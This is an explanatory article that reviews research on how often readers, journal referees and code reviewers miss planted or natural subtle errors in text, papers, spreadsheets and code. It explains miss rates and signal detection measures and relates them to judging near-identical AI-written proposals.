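# How often people miss subtle errors in long texts and code, and what that means for choosing among AI proposals

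## What counts as a missed error, and how is it measured?

Editors, referees and fellow programmers often check manuscripts, papers and code for mistakes before the work reaches its users. Researchers in psychology, medicine and software engineering have run experiments to find out how well this works. Their basic measure is the share of known errors that a reader fails to report. This measure now also matters to people choosing between pieces of AI-written work, since two versions can look alike when only one is sound.

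A small program shows how little the two versions need to differ. This function takes a request for vacation days and returns the employee's new balance:

```
def approve(days, balance):
    if days > 0 and days <= balance:
        return balance - days
    return balance
```

Here is a copy with one check missing:

```
def approve(days, balance):
    if days <= balance:
        return balance - days
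    return balance
```

With a balance of 10, a request for 3 days leaves 7 in both versions, and both reject a request for 12. They differ only when someone enters a negative number. A request for −5 days leaves the first balance at 10 and raises the second to 15. The copy runs, reads naturally, and would pass any test limited to sensible requests. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) put a flaw of this kind into a 145-line code change about employee vacations and asked developers to review it.

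An *artifact* is the whole thing a reader checks, such as a report, paper, spreadsheet, program or change to a program. A *subtle error* is small and looks normal, but changes the artifact's meaning or behavior. In prose, it might be a dropped "not" or a dose in the wrong unit. A *planted error* is one that researchers insert so that they know what there is to find. The *miss rate*, written *m*, is the share of known errors, planted or not, that a reader does not report. A *false alarm* is a report of an error where there is none. Both definitions depend on what the reader reports, which may differ from what the reader noticed.

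### How a planted-error study runs

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary document contains, so counting the errors that readers find doesn't show what share they missed. Researchers therefore plant errors in a document they believe is sound, give it to readers, and check which of the planted errors the readers report.

Each step needs some care, as the vacation study shows. Braz and colleagues wrote the code themselves so that no participant would already know it, and had two senior developers confirm that it contained only the intended problems. Otherwise, a participant who pointed out a real flaw that the researchers had overlooked would be recorded as raising a false alarm. Each participant then received one of two versions, one with the unchecked quantity and the other with a database query open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands into an input field.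 Both versions also contained an ordinary bug unrelated to security, so the researchers could check whether people who missed the security flaw had simply not been trying.

Readers can find different errors depending on what they are told beforehand. The researchers told participants that the study was about improving code review (reading a proposed code change before it is accepted) and did not mention security. They wanted to avoid what psychologists call demand characteristics, where people guess the purpose of an experiment and change their behavior to fit it. After the first review, the researchers revealed that the code had a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited participants who had missed it to look again. The second review helps separate developers who could not recognize the flaw from those who could but had not been looking for security flaws.

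Then someone has to decide what counts as a catch. In this study, one author classified every remark as a detection or not, a second author also went through most of them, and the two compared their verdicts with the participants' own accounts. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. Raters later saw that description beside a critique of the code and marked on a seven-point scale whether the critique had pointed out that particular bug. They also judged whether the critique contained a "fake problem", the study's term for a false alarm. Raters agreed with one another more on whether a critique named the known bug than on looser questions, such as whether it had missed anything serious, which is a fairly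 strong practical argument for planting bugs.

The drawback of planted errors is that they are not a sample of the errors people meet. The OpenAI contractors were instructed to check that an AI critic missed each new bug at least once in three attempts. Unsurprisingly, these bugs were harder to catch than a comparison set of ChatGPT's own mistakes, and more severe. But the comparison set was biased toward easier errors, because it held only mistakes that a human rater had already caught. Any collection of known natural errors leaves out the ones nobody has noticed, so a miss rate measured on it is probably too low for natural errors in general. Planting can also make errors too easy to catch, if the edit leaves a trace such as a sentence in a different voice. McAleese and colleagues checked for such traces by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code, but small models struggled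 to do it.

Participants also know that they are in a study. Braz and colleagues concede that developers reviewing their own projects have more at stake and may pay closer attention. But a volunteer with one short file and no other work waiting may read more closely than a developer who has been reviewing changes all afternoon. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. A miss rate from an experiment therefore applies to the artifact, flaw and instructions tested, and applying it to other settings requires justification.

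### Three ways to miss

Readers miss errors for different reasons, which a miss rate does not distinguish. The clearest evidence on causes comes from radiology, where researchers have tracked the eyes of doctors reading medical images. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a scheme that Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody developed from recordings of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. In a *search error*, the eyes never land on the nodule. In a *recognition error*, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the reader noticed anything of interest. In a *decision error*, the reader looks at it for a long time or repeatedly but does not report it. The clinicians' misses were roughly 30% search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

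The scheme fits the vacation function well enough. One reviewer skips the function because it looks routine. Another reads the condition `days <= balance`, finds it sensible and moves on. A third thinks of negative numbers but decides that the web form must already block them. Unlike a nodule, a missing check isn't there to be seen, so a reviewer can at best look at the place where it should have been.

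Researchers tell the second and third kinds of miss apart only by how long the person looked. In the early X-ray work, a miss counted as a recognition error if the gaze stayed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and as a decision error if it stayed longer (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). A later review, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, argues that a single cut-off may misclassify misses, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. This objection presumably applies more strongly to text and code, where one line takes a moment to understand and the next may take a minute.

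*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) makes finer distinctions, two of which matter for proofreading and code review. A reader may see a problem but forget it before writing any comments, or may see it but say nothing for lack of confidence. The latter happened in the vacation study, where a few developers said that they had spotted the SQL flaw at once but weren't sure that it was one. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged which arm of a cross was longer while an unexpected red line appeared off to one side. About 29% said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. When made to guess which side the line had been on, 64% of these people were right, compared with 50% expected by chance, so some of those counted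 as blind to the line had seen it but were reluctant to report it.

The remedy for a missed error depends on why the reader didn't report it. Instructions or incentives to speak up can help a reader who stays silent out of doubt, but they do little for one who never looked at the line. That reader needs a better search strategy or a display that draws attention to the line.

### Telling a discerning reader from a suspicious one

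A reader who flags every file as flawed has a miss rate of zero, but the flags don't help anyone tell flawed files from sound ones. A fair measure of checking must therefore include how the reader responds to sound files. The standard tool for this is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the basic model in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each file gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Flawed files give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some sound files look worse than some flawed ones. The reader sets a threshold, called the *criterion*, and flags any file whose impression is above it.

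Two numbers describe such a reader. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression that flawed files make and the average that sound files make, in units of their spread. The criterion measure *c* gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. With *H* for the share of flawed files flagged (the hit rate, which is 1 − *m*) and *FA* for the share of sound files flagged,

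d′ = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)  and  *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)].

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for one half, a positive number for larger proportions and a negative number for smaller ones.

Suppose a reader checks 200 files, half of them flawed, and flags 60 of the flawed files and 20 of the sound ones. The miss rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Since z(0.60) ≈ 0.25 and z(0.20) ≈ −0.84, d′ ≈ 1.1. The criterion is about +0.29, and a positive value means the reader leans towards letting files pass. The table compares this reader with two others who each have half the miss rate.

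| Reader | Flawed files flagged (of 100) | Sound files flagged (of 100) | Miss rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 40% | 1.1 | +0.29 |
| More suspicious | 80 | 40 | 20% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| More discerning | 80 | 20 | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |

The suspicious reader misses half as many flawed files as the first reader but is no better at telling flawed files from sound ones. This reader has a lower threshold for flagging a file, and so also sends back twenty more sound files. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the change, because both readers judge 140 of the 200 files correctly. Only the third reader is better at telling flawed files from sound ones. If an experiment reports a lower miss rate after some intervention but gives no false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether its readers became better at spotting errors or just more willing to flag files.

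Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a drift in the inspectors' criterion, while their sensitivity stays the same. AI reviewers' criteria can change too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models audit recommendations, some sound and some with a planted error. When the recommendations came with longer accounts of how an assistant had supposedly checked them, detection stayed near its maximum, but one model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun applying these measures to people who oversee AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use them to score checking tasks in a test of how well people work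 with an AI assistant.

A reader can also score a hit by luck. In the worked example, suppose the reader finds the planted flaw in 50 of the 100 flawed files and flags a fifth of the other 50 over imaginary problems, the same rate as for sound files. The reader has then flagged 60 flawed files, so the miss rate is 40%, but it rises to 50% if a hit requires naming the actual flaw. Chen and colleagues record "right-reason hits", which are rejections that name the requirement actually violated. Studies differ in how strictly they score hits, and looser scoring gives lower miss rates for the same reading.

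The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the second assumption particularly suspect, and when it fails, d′ changes with the criterion. Perfect scores cause a smaller problem, because z is infinite at 0 and at 1. A common fix, which Nartker and colleagues used in their 2025 experiments, is to add half a case to every cell of the count, so that 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21.

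The bigger obstacle is that calculating d′ requires texts or code without errors, and many studies don't include any. Every participant in the vacation study received flawed code, so the study produced a miss rate but no false-alarm rate. Long documents are also difficult because nobody can count the places in a forty-page report where an error could have occurred but didn't. Researchers can still count false alarms per document, but they can't use that count to calculate d′.

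### The just-noticeable difference

Miss rates describe how a reader does with one text or piece of code. For a reader comparing two versions side by side, psychologists have an older measure, the *just-noticeable difference*, which is the smallest difference a person detects at a stated rate. In a two-way choice, such as which of two weights is heavier, that rate is often 75%, halfway between guessing (50%) and always being right (100%). The same person may notice a given difference on one trial and miss it on the next, so the experimenter runs many trials with differences of several sizes and finds the size at which 75% of answers are right.

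Weight can be measured in grams, but text and code have no such scale, and the number of changed characters or lines is a poor measure of a change's consequences. Removing the check from the vacation function deletes thirteen characters and lets any employee add days at will. Rewording every comment in the same program could change hundreds of characters without affecting its behavior. For *near-identical proposals*, meaning AI outputs for the same task that a reader can barely tell apart though one may contain a consequential flaw, the relevant threshold is for detecting a difference in soundness. Two proposals can differ visibly in wording and layout and still fall below that threshold, in which case a reader who must pick one will choose the sound version less than three-quarters of the time.

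## How often do readers miss small errors in prose?

Readers can miss some small errors far more often than others that look equally small. In experiments, university students missed about a tenth of repeated nouns, a third of omitted "the"s, more than half of repeated "the"s and almost four-fifths of one kind of subject-verb mismatch. Poor knowledge of grammar explains only part of this, since most readers recognize such errors when asked about the sentence directly.

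### Single sentences

Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, showed 51 students one sentence at a time while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each test sentence had four versions. One was correct, such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet", and the others repeated "the", repeated "swing" or left out "the". After the student removed the sentence from the screen, the researchers asked whether anything had been wrong with it. Twice as many other sentences, all correct, were followed by ordinary comprehension questions. The researchers mixed the two kinds of question so that students would read for meaning rather than proofread.

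Students noticed the repeated noun on 90% of trials, the missing "the" on 67.5% and the repeated "the" on 46%. They reported an error in only 3% of the correct sentences. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 3.2 for the repeated noun and 1.8 for the repeated "the". The repeated "the" really is harder to notice, because students didn't know which error was coming, if any, and so can't have set a stricter threshold for one than for the other. Staub and colleagues suspect that people would catch even fewer errors in everyday reading, because these students knew they would be asked about errors.

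Readers miss small errors even when they read aloud. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, describe an experiment in which people read out sentences containing a doubled "the" or a doubled "one". They dropped a repeated "the" more than 30% of the time, but a repeated "one" less than 5% of the time. The two words are the same length, so shortness alone can't explain the omissions.

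Readers do better with swapped words. Mirault, Snell and Grainger asked people to judge five-word French sentences equivalent to "The white was cat big", and their participants accepted 12% to 16% of them as correct. *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reports similar rates in English on two tasks. In the first, 50 students judged as quickly as they could whether each sentence was well formed, and missed 13.3% of the swaps. In the second, 63 students read mainly for comprehension and missed 14.4%. The students who were looking for errors did only slightly better than those reading for meaning.

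*Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (Staub, Wolf and Dillon, 2026) reports the highest miss rate. The test sentences had a singular subject and a plural verb, with a plural noun in between that makes the verb sound right, as in "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles". The 77 students, again reading for comprehension, reported 21.7% of these errors, and the median student caught three out of twenty. The researchers later showed 28 of the students one such sentence on paper and asked whether it was grammatical. Twenty said no and correctly explained why.

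The researchers then repeated the experiment with 69 other students and added some blatant errors, such as "The driveway were slick". These students detected more of the subtler errors (35.5%), but they also rejected more of the correct sentences (12.5%, compared with 8.5% before). Calculated from these averages, d′ rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, while the criterion *c* fell from about 1.1 to 0.8. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from students being more willing to call any sentence wrong.

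| Error | Example | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | off the swing swing | 10% | 3% |
| Swapped neighbors, reading for comprehension | The boy on sat the school bus | 14% | 8% |
| Missing "the" | jumped off swing | 33% | 3% |
| Repeated "the" | off the the swing | 54% | 3% |
| Verb disagrees with its subject, blatant errors mixed in | The editor of the magazines are | 65% | 13% |
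| Verb disagrees with its subject, no blatant errors | The editor of the magazines are | 78% | 9% |

### Whole texts

In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) gave Danish high school students two printed texts of roughly 700 and 800 words, containing 100 errors in total. The researchers told the students to skim, underline every language error they noticed and not go back. The 211 students in the analysis found 54% of the errors on average, with individual students finding between 1 and 92. They also underlined about a dozen correct words each.

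Students caught 71% of word-order errors, 59% of wrong verb forms, 55% of articles or adjectives that didn't match the gender of their noun, and 33% of misspellings. The errors were of kinds that native speakers or learners of Danish actually make, so the four groups differ in several ways at once, and the researchers warn against comparing their rates directly. Comparisons within a group are safer. Students caught 68% of mix-ups between the infinitive and the present tense when the two forms sound different, as in the Danish verb for "travel", but only 50% when they sound the same, as in the verb for "drive". Danes also make the same-sounding mix-ups more often, so readers may overlook them because the wrong form sounds right or because they are used to seeing it.

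These students averaged 16.8 out of 17 on a quiz covering the same grammar rules, yet all of them overlooked errors in the texts. They got 12% of the spelling questions wrong, far below the 67% of misspellings they missed in the texts. The texts had unusually many errors, about one every fifteen words, which matters because people search differently when errors are rare.

In English-language experiments, readers have generally caught misspellings more often than grammar errors, the reverse of the Danish result. Søby and colleagues point out that researchers have counted very different kinds of errors as misspellings and grammar errors. Most of the Danish misspellings sounded like the right word, as "definately" does in English. In a French experiment that they cite, readers caught scrambled typos such as "toujousr" for "toujours" most often, grammar errors less often, and misspellings that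 leave the pronunciation unchanged least often.

A *real-word error* is a correctly spelled but wrong word, such as "form" for "from". A spell checker that looks up words one at a time won't flag it, and a reader can catch it only by noticing that it doesn't fit the sentence. In two eye-tracking experiments on proofreading, participants caught real-word errors less often than misspellings. They were also worse at catching errors in function words (short grammatical words such as "the", "to" and "of") than in content words such as nouns and verbs, which agrees with the results for single sentences.

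The same two experiments tested the common belief that people proofread their own writing worse than other people's. In an earlier experiment that supported this belief, students spent half an hour writing about student life, and twenty minutes later those who checked their own essay found fewer errors than those who checked a stranger's. Familiarity with the text can't fully explain this result, because students who had first read an error-free copy of a stranger's essay did better than those who hadn't. The first of the two later experiments found no disadvantage for people checking their own essays. In the second, participants also studied their text until they knew it very well, and the disadvantage was weak and not statistically significant. The experimental evidence that writers are worse at checking their own work is therefore mixed.

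Readers can find some errors by looking at a single word, but they can find others only by putting several words together. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, notes that younger adults need more attention to find errors that span several words, and that proofreading also takes more attention when the text is hard to understand. People keep their knowledge of words as they age but lose some capacity for attention, so comparing age groups can test how much attention matters. Shafto's older participants, who averaged about 71, knew more words than those aged about 20 but could repeat slightly shorter strings of digits.

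Other comparisons by age give mixed results. Barton (2022), in *Sensitivity to linguistic difficulty during reading*, found that older readers detected some grammatical errors less often than younger ones, and that differences in word skipping didn't explain this. In *Metacognition and proofreading* (2017), younger and older adults were equally accurate at circling errors of varying complexity in passages. Any effect of age probably depends on which errors the text contains.

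### Why readers overlook errors in front of them

Readers may miss some errors because they never look directly at them. Readers often skip short words, and the students in the swing experiment looked directly at both copies of a repeated "the" on only a fifth of trials. They noticed the error on 66% of those trials, compared with about 40% when they had looked at only one copy. If looking at both copies caused the difference, making every reader do so would cut the miss rate from 54% to 34%. Skipping could then account for somewhat more than a third of the misses, but not the rest. When the repeated word was a noun, students caught about 90% of the errors whether they had looked at one copy or both.

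Results for swapped words are similar. Students missed 11% of the swaps when they had looked at both words, and 16% or 17% when they had skipped at least one. In a small experiment that Huang and Staub describe in their review, seventeen children aged seven and eight read the swing sentences slowly and often looked at both copies of the repeated "the". They skipped far less than adults do, but effectively failed to notice the repetition. They reported an error in 18% of these sentences, about the same rate as for correct ones.

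Mirault and colleagues suggested that readers process several neighboring words at once. In "The white was cat big", a reader may recognize "cat" before "was" and then use knowledge of grammar to put the two words in their usual order. This could explain why readers miss swapped words, but there is a good deal of evidence against the theory. If people processed the next word along with the current one, they should look longer at the current word when the next one is rare, and most controlled experiments find no such delay. When researchers flash two words so briefly that reading even one is hard, and then ask about both, people perform as though they had taken in only one. The theory also does not obviously explain why readers overlook a missing word, or why they miss a repeated "the" but catch a repeated noun.

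In one computer model of parallel reading, each word must fit a slot of roughly its own length, so readers should not confuse the order of a short word and a long one. In the first of Huang and Staub's swap experiments, students still missed 9% to 13% of these swaps, depending on the kind of words, though they missed more when both words were short, up to 24% for pairs such as a noun and an adjective.

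The remaining account is that readers infer what the sentence was supposed to be. Edward Gibson and colleagues call this the noisy-channel theory, because it treats a text as a message that may have picked up errors on the way from the writer's mind to the reader's. The reader unconsciously weighs possible intended sentences by Bayes' rule:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended).

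The first factor on the right is how likely someone is to mean that sentence. The second is how likely a writer's mistake or a reader's misreading is to turn that sentence into what the reader saw.

Staub and colleagues used this idea to explain why readers miss a repeated "the". Readers often recognize "the" in peripheral vision before looking directly at it, so they sometimes register a single "the" twice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this happens once in 100 readings and that only one "the" in 10,000 is actually doubled in print. An apparent repetition is then a hundred times more likely to be a misperception than a real error, so the reader is usually right to ignore it. Readers register a noun such as "swing" twice much less often. If that happens once in 100,000 readings, and nouns are doubled in print as often as "the", an apparent repetition is ten times more likely to be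 real than misperceived.

This account also fits the finding that readers catch fewer spelling errors in words they could have guessed from the context. But one of the theory's predictions failed. Gibson and colleagues had argued that readers should be quicker to restore a missing word than to ignore an extra one, but students overlooked the extra "the" more often than the missing one. Staub's eye-movement explanation is compatible with this result but doesn't predict it.

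Timing is a more serious problem for the original theory. If readers first perceive the error and then correct it, the correction should slow them down at least briefly. But Staub, McMurray and Wickett (2024), in *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading*, found that when readers failed to notice a missing or repeated function word, their eyes moved just as they did through a correct sentence. The researchers concluded that the correction happens during perception, before the error can interrupt reading.

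The 2026 experiments on subject-verb errors support the same conclusion. Students who noticed the error spent roughly three-quarters of a second longer on the sentence, mostly because they reread it. Students who missed it spent no longer on the sentence than on a correct one. Their eyes did stay 20 to 45 milliseconds longer around the verb, but Staub and colleagues could attribute this to a plural verb being less predictable after a singular subject. Readers who missed an error don't seem to have been skimming, since they didn't read those sentences faster than usual.

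Inference therefore explains more of the evidence than skipping or parallel processing, though skipping clearly contributes. Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2024) connect the two in *Eye-movements during reading and noisy-channel inference making*. They found that where readers' eyes landed in a sentence was associated with how likely they were to infer a missing "to" or disregard an extra one. Readers have weaker evidence about a word they skip, so they rely more on expectation. It is less certain what happens when a reader misses an error without slowing down. Staub and colleagues say the error may cause no difficulty, or difficulty that eye movements don't reveal. Either way, a proofreader who has missed an error like this may have had no moment of doubt to report, so asking which passages felt wrong won't necessarily reveal it.

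### Errors of meaning

Unlike a repeated "the", which is harmless, the errors that do damage in a contract or a set of medical instructions often leave a grammatical sentence that says the wrong thing. One of the experiments above tested something close to this. Staub and colleagues removed the word "to" from some of the sentences that the 77 students read, so that Tom "tossed the ball his dog". The result is grammatical, but it means that Tom threw the dog to the ball. Students missed 30% of these errors, compared with 78% of the subject-verb errors in the same session. An error of meaning can thus be easier to notice than an error of grammar, at least when the meaning is absurd.

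Readers sometimes repair even absurd sentences. After reading "The mother gave the candle the daughter", people in Gibson's experiments often agreed that the daughter had received something, as if they had read "to the daughter". They did this less often when many of the surrounding sentences were also implausible. Huang and Staub caution in their review that a participant who answers this way may have noticed the error and answered according to what the writer must have meant. The type of error also matters. People are fairly likely to read "The ball fell from the floor to the table" the sensible way round, but they seldom do this with "The ball kicked the boy". Speakers often mix up prepositions, so the first sentence could believably be a slip.

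Psychologists call it a *semantic illusion* when people accept a false statement that they know enough to reject. The standard example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Moses fits the biblical setting well enough that they don't check the name. Søby and colleagues mention such failures as a sign that people sometimes process text only shallowly, and that the depth of processing varies with the reader and the purpose.

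None of the experiments described here removed a "not" or altered a number, but such changes are probably harder to catch than a dog thrown to a ball. "The auditors found evidence of fraud" reads as naturally as "The auditors found no evidence of fraud", and a dose of 50 milligrams looks no stranger than one of 15. Readers who don't already know the right answer can catch the change only if it conflicts with something elsewhere in the document, and those who do know it may see the expected word or figure instead of the printed one, as happens with "the". Readers therefore probably miss wrong sentences that sound reasonable more often than the 30% rate for absurd ones.

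## How often do experts miss serious errors in long documents?

Experts who review research papers usually miss most of the serious errors planted in them as a test. In three experiments at medical journals, the average reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of these errors. Catching them takes judgment as well as careful reading, because a well-written sentence can describe a badly designed trial. People who inspect small spreadsheets do better, typically finding half to two-thirds of the errors when they work alone.

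### Journal reviewers

Before publishing a paper, most scientific journals ask a few researchers in the same field to read it and advise the editor. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) tested this system by sending a fictitious report to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The report described a trial in which the drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. It contained 10 deliberate major errors, each serious enough to invalidate or badly weaken the conclusions, and 13 minor ones.

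The 203 reviewers found about a third of the major errors and a smaller share of the minor ones. About 68% didn't realize that the results didn't support the conclusions. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 117 advised rejecting the manuscript, 67 asked for revisions and 15 advised accepting it.

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, got a similar result with a real paper. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper the journal had accepted but not yet printed, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Martyn (2011), one of the researchers, writes in *Peer review* that a few reviewers mentioned four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and "quite a lot didn't detect any".

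That experiment mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they must sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they found. Reviewers who didn't know they were in a study did about as well as those who knew, which eases the worry that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hiding the authors' names did, however, seem to roughly halve the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection.

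The largest of the three experiments also took place at the *BMJ*. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published reports of randomized trials, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each, and sent the reports, several months apart, to about 600 reviewers. Their later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), found that reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed 71%, 70% and 67%.

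Loose scoring is unlikely to explain these figures, since two researchers independently counted the errors each reviewer found and agreed closely. Dropouts slightly inflate the results for the later papers, because reviewers who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. Some participants also looked up the original articles, realized the errors were deliberate, and searched harder.

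Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how the trial assigned its participants that can make the comparison unfair. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. Schroter and colleagues thought the papers were so poor that rejection was the most appropriate recommendation, but about a third of reviewers didn't recommend rejecting the first paper. Many of them may have asked for revisions rather than supporting publication of the paper as it stood.

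Reviewers also differed more than chance would predict. If they had all had the same 29% chance of finding each major error in the first paper, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 1.4 errors. It was actually 1.9, according to the 2008 analysis quoted in *Keep calm and carry on*. So although reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors on average, some found most of them and others found one or none.

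Reviewers miss many natural errors as well as planted ones, which might be unusually hard to find. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. Reviewers may notice a missing detail but think it too trivial to mention, so they probably noticed more than a fifth.

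Researchers still cite these experiments. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026) repeats the finding that reviewers caught about three errors in nine, and adds that nearly 25% of reviewers found one major error or none. Newer planted-error studies have tended to test AI systems instead of people. Litvak (2026) tested them on psychology papers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used papers in astrophysics and machine learning.

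In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some identified valid criticisms that only an AI reviewer had made, including one that a participant called a major issue. This confirms that human reviewers at leading journals still overlook real problems, but the study can't show how often, because it had no full list of each paper's flaws.

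### Training

In the 2004 trial, Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. Most of the trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve, and on the next paper they found more of the nine major errors. Reviewers found 3.14 on average with the package and 2.96 with the workshop, compared with 2.13 without training. But even the best group missed 65% of the errors. About six months after the training, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each group's initial performance.

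Training had a more lasting effect on verdicts. Of the reviewers who had used the package, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the untrained group. Training may mostly have made reviewers stricter, which in signal detection theory would be a change in criterion, not sensitivity. We can't tell from this trial, because all three papers were badly flawed.

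Other research also offers little evidence that short courses help. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998) examined a four-hour workshop at the journal where Baxt and colleagues ran their experiment, and found no effect on later reviews. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten randomized trials published up to April 2022. In the only trial that measured error detection, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7, but Cochrane has little confidence in the result. Longer training may help more. Schroter and colleagues note that earlier research linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviews, though people who choose such training may also differ from other reviewers.

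### Flaws that reviewers see but don't report

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected in a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education* that a reviewer who has found three fatal flaws in a paper has little reason to list six more. She had reviewed one of the *BMJ*'s doctored papers without knowing it was part of an experiment. In her review, she listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller account, but the editors never asked for one. She was sure that many other reviewers would have done the same.

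Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* at the time, replied that Greenhalgh had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, it was wrong. He offered no figures either. Smith, Schroter and their co-authors had acknowledged in their 2004 paper that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the manuscript.

The experiments suggest that stopping early doesn't explain most of the misses, because reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who thought the paper could be saved. In the migraine experiment, reviewers who advised rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, too, reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors. Reviewers who ask for revisions have good reason to list what needs fixing,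 so it's hard to believe that they saw most of the major errors and didn't report them. Reviewers who advised rejection may well have noticed more than they wrote down, so Greenhalgh's objection is reasonable for them. But it doesn't explain the more worrying misses, by reviewers who didn't advise rejection.

Another way to test the objection is to ask people to find errors instead of giving a verdict. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published heart failure study. A discrepancy meant two or more statements or results that can't all be true. The study contained 39, none planted for the test. The researchers had found 37 through long analysis, and the participants found two more.

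Some of the discrepancies could be found with simple arithmetic. One table reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a condition, which is impossible because each patient accounts for half a percent. Another table gave the change from 1546 to 1539 as −29.3 instead of −7. Participants missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of participants found none. 82% missed even the discrepancy that was noticed most often.

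This result probably exaggerates what a careful expert would miss. Half of the participants were medical students, and the median time among those who recorded it was 20 minutes. But participants who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Participants also didn't always do what the instructions asked. Many said afterwards that they had read the results for their conclusions or compared the two groups of patients, and only 30% described searching both of the first two tables for discrepancies.

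People who are committed to finding errors do considerably better. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each searched 100 trial reports, typically spending 23 minutes on each report. They and a senior colleague agreed on 479 discrepancies. Of these, 299 had been noticed by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two, 69 by all three, and 33 by only the senior colleague. These counts imply that the three scientists missed an average of 54% of the known discrepancies. The true rate is higher if all four people overlooked others. The scientists were searching for discrepancies as part of their own research, so they probably left out few that they had seen. Some of the misses in peer review may therefore be errors that reviewers saw but didn't report, but people also miss about half of the errors when finding them is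 the whole job.

### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are useful for measuring how often people miss errors because people usually agree on whether a formula is wrong. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students inspect it. They first worked alone and found 63% of the errors. They then inspected it again in groups of three and found 83%.

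Groups miss fewer errors than individuals, but more than they would if each person's misses were unrelated to the others'. If three people each miss 37% of the errors independently, all three should miss the same error only 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The groups missed 17%, probably because some errors are hard for everyone, so a second or third reader tends to overlook the same errors as the first.

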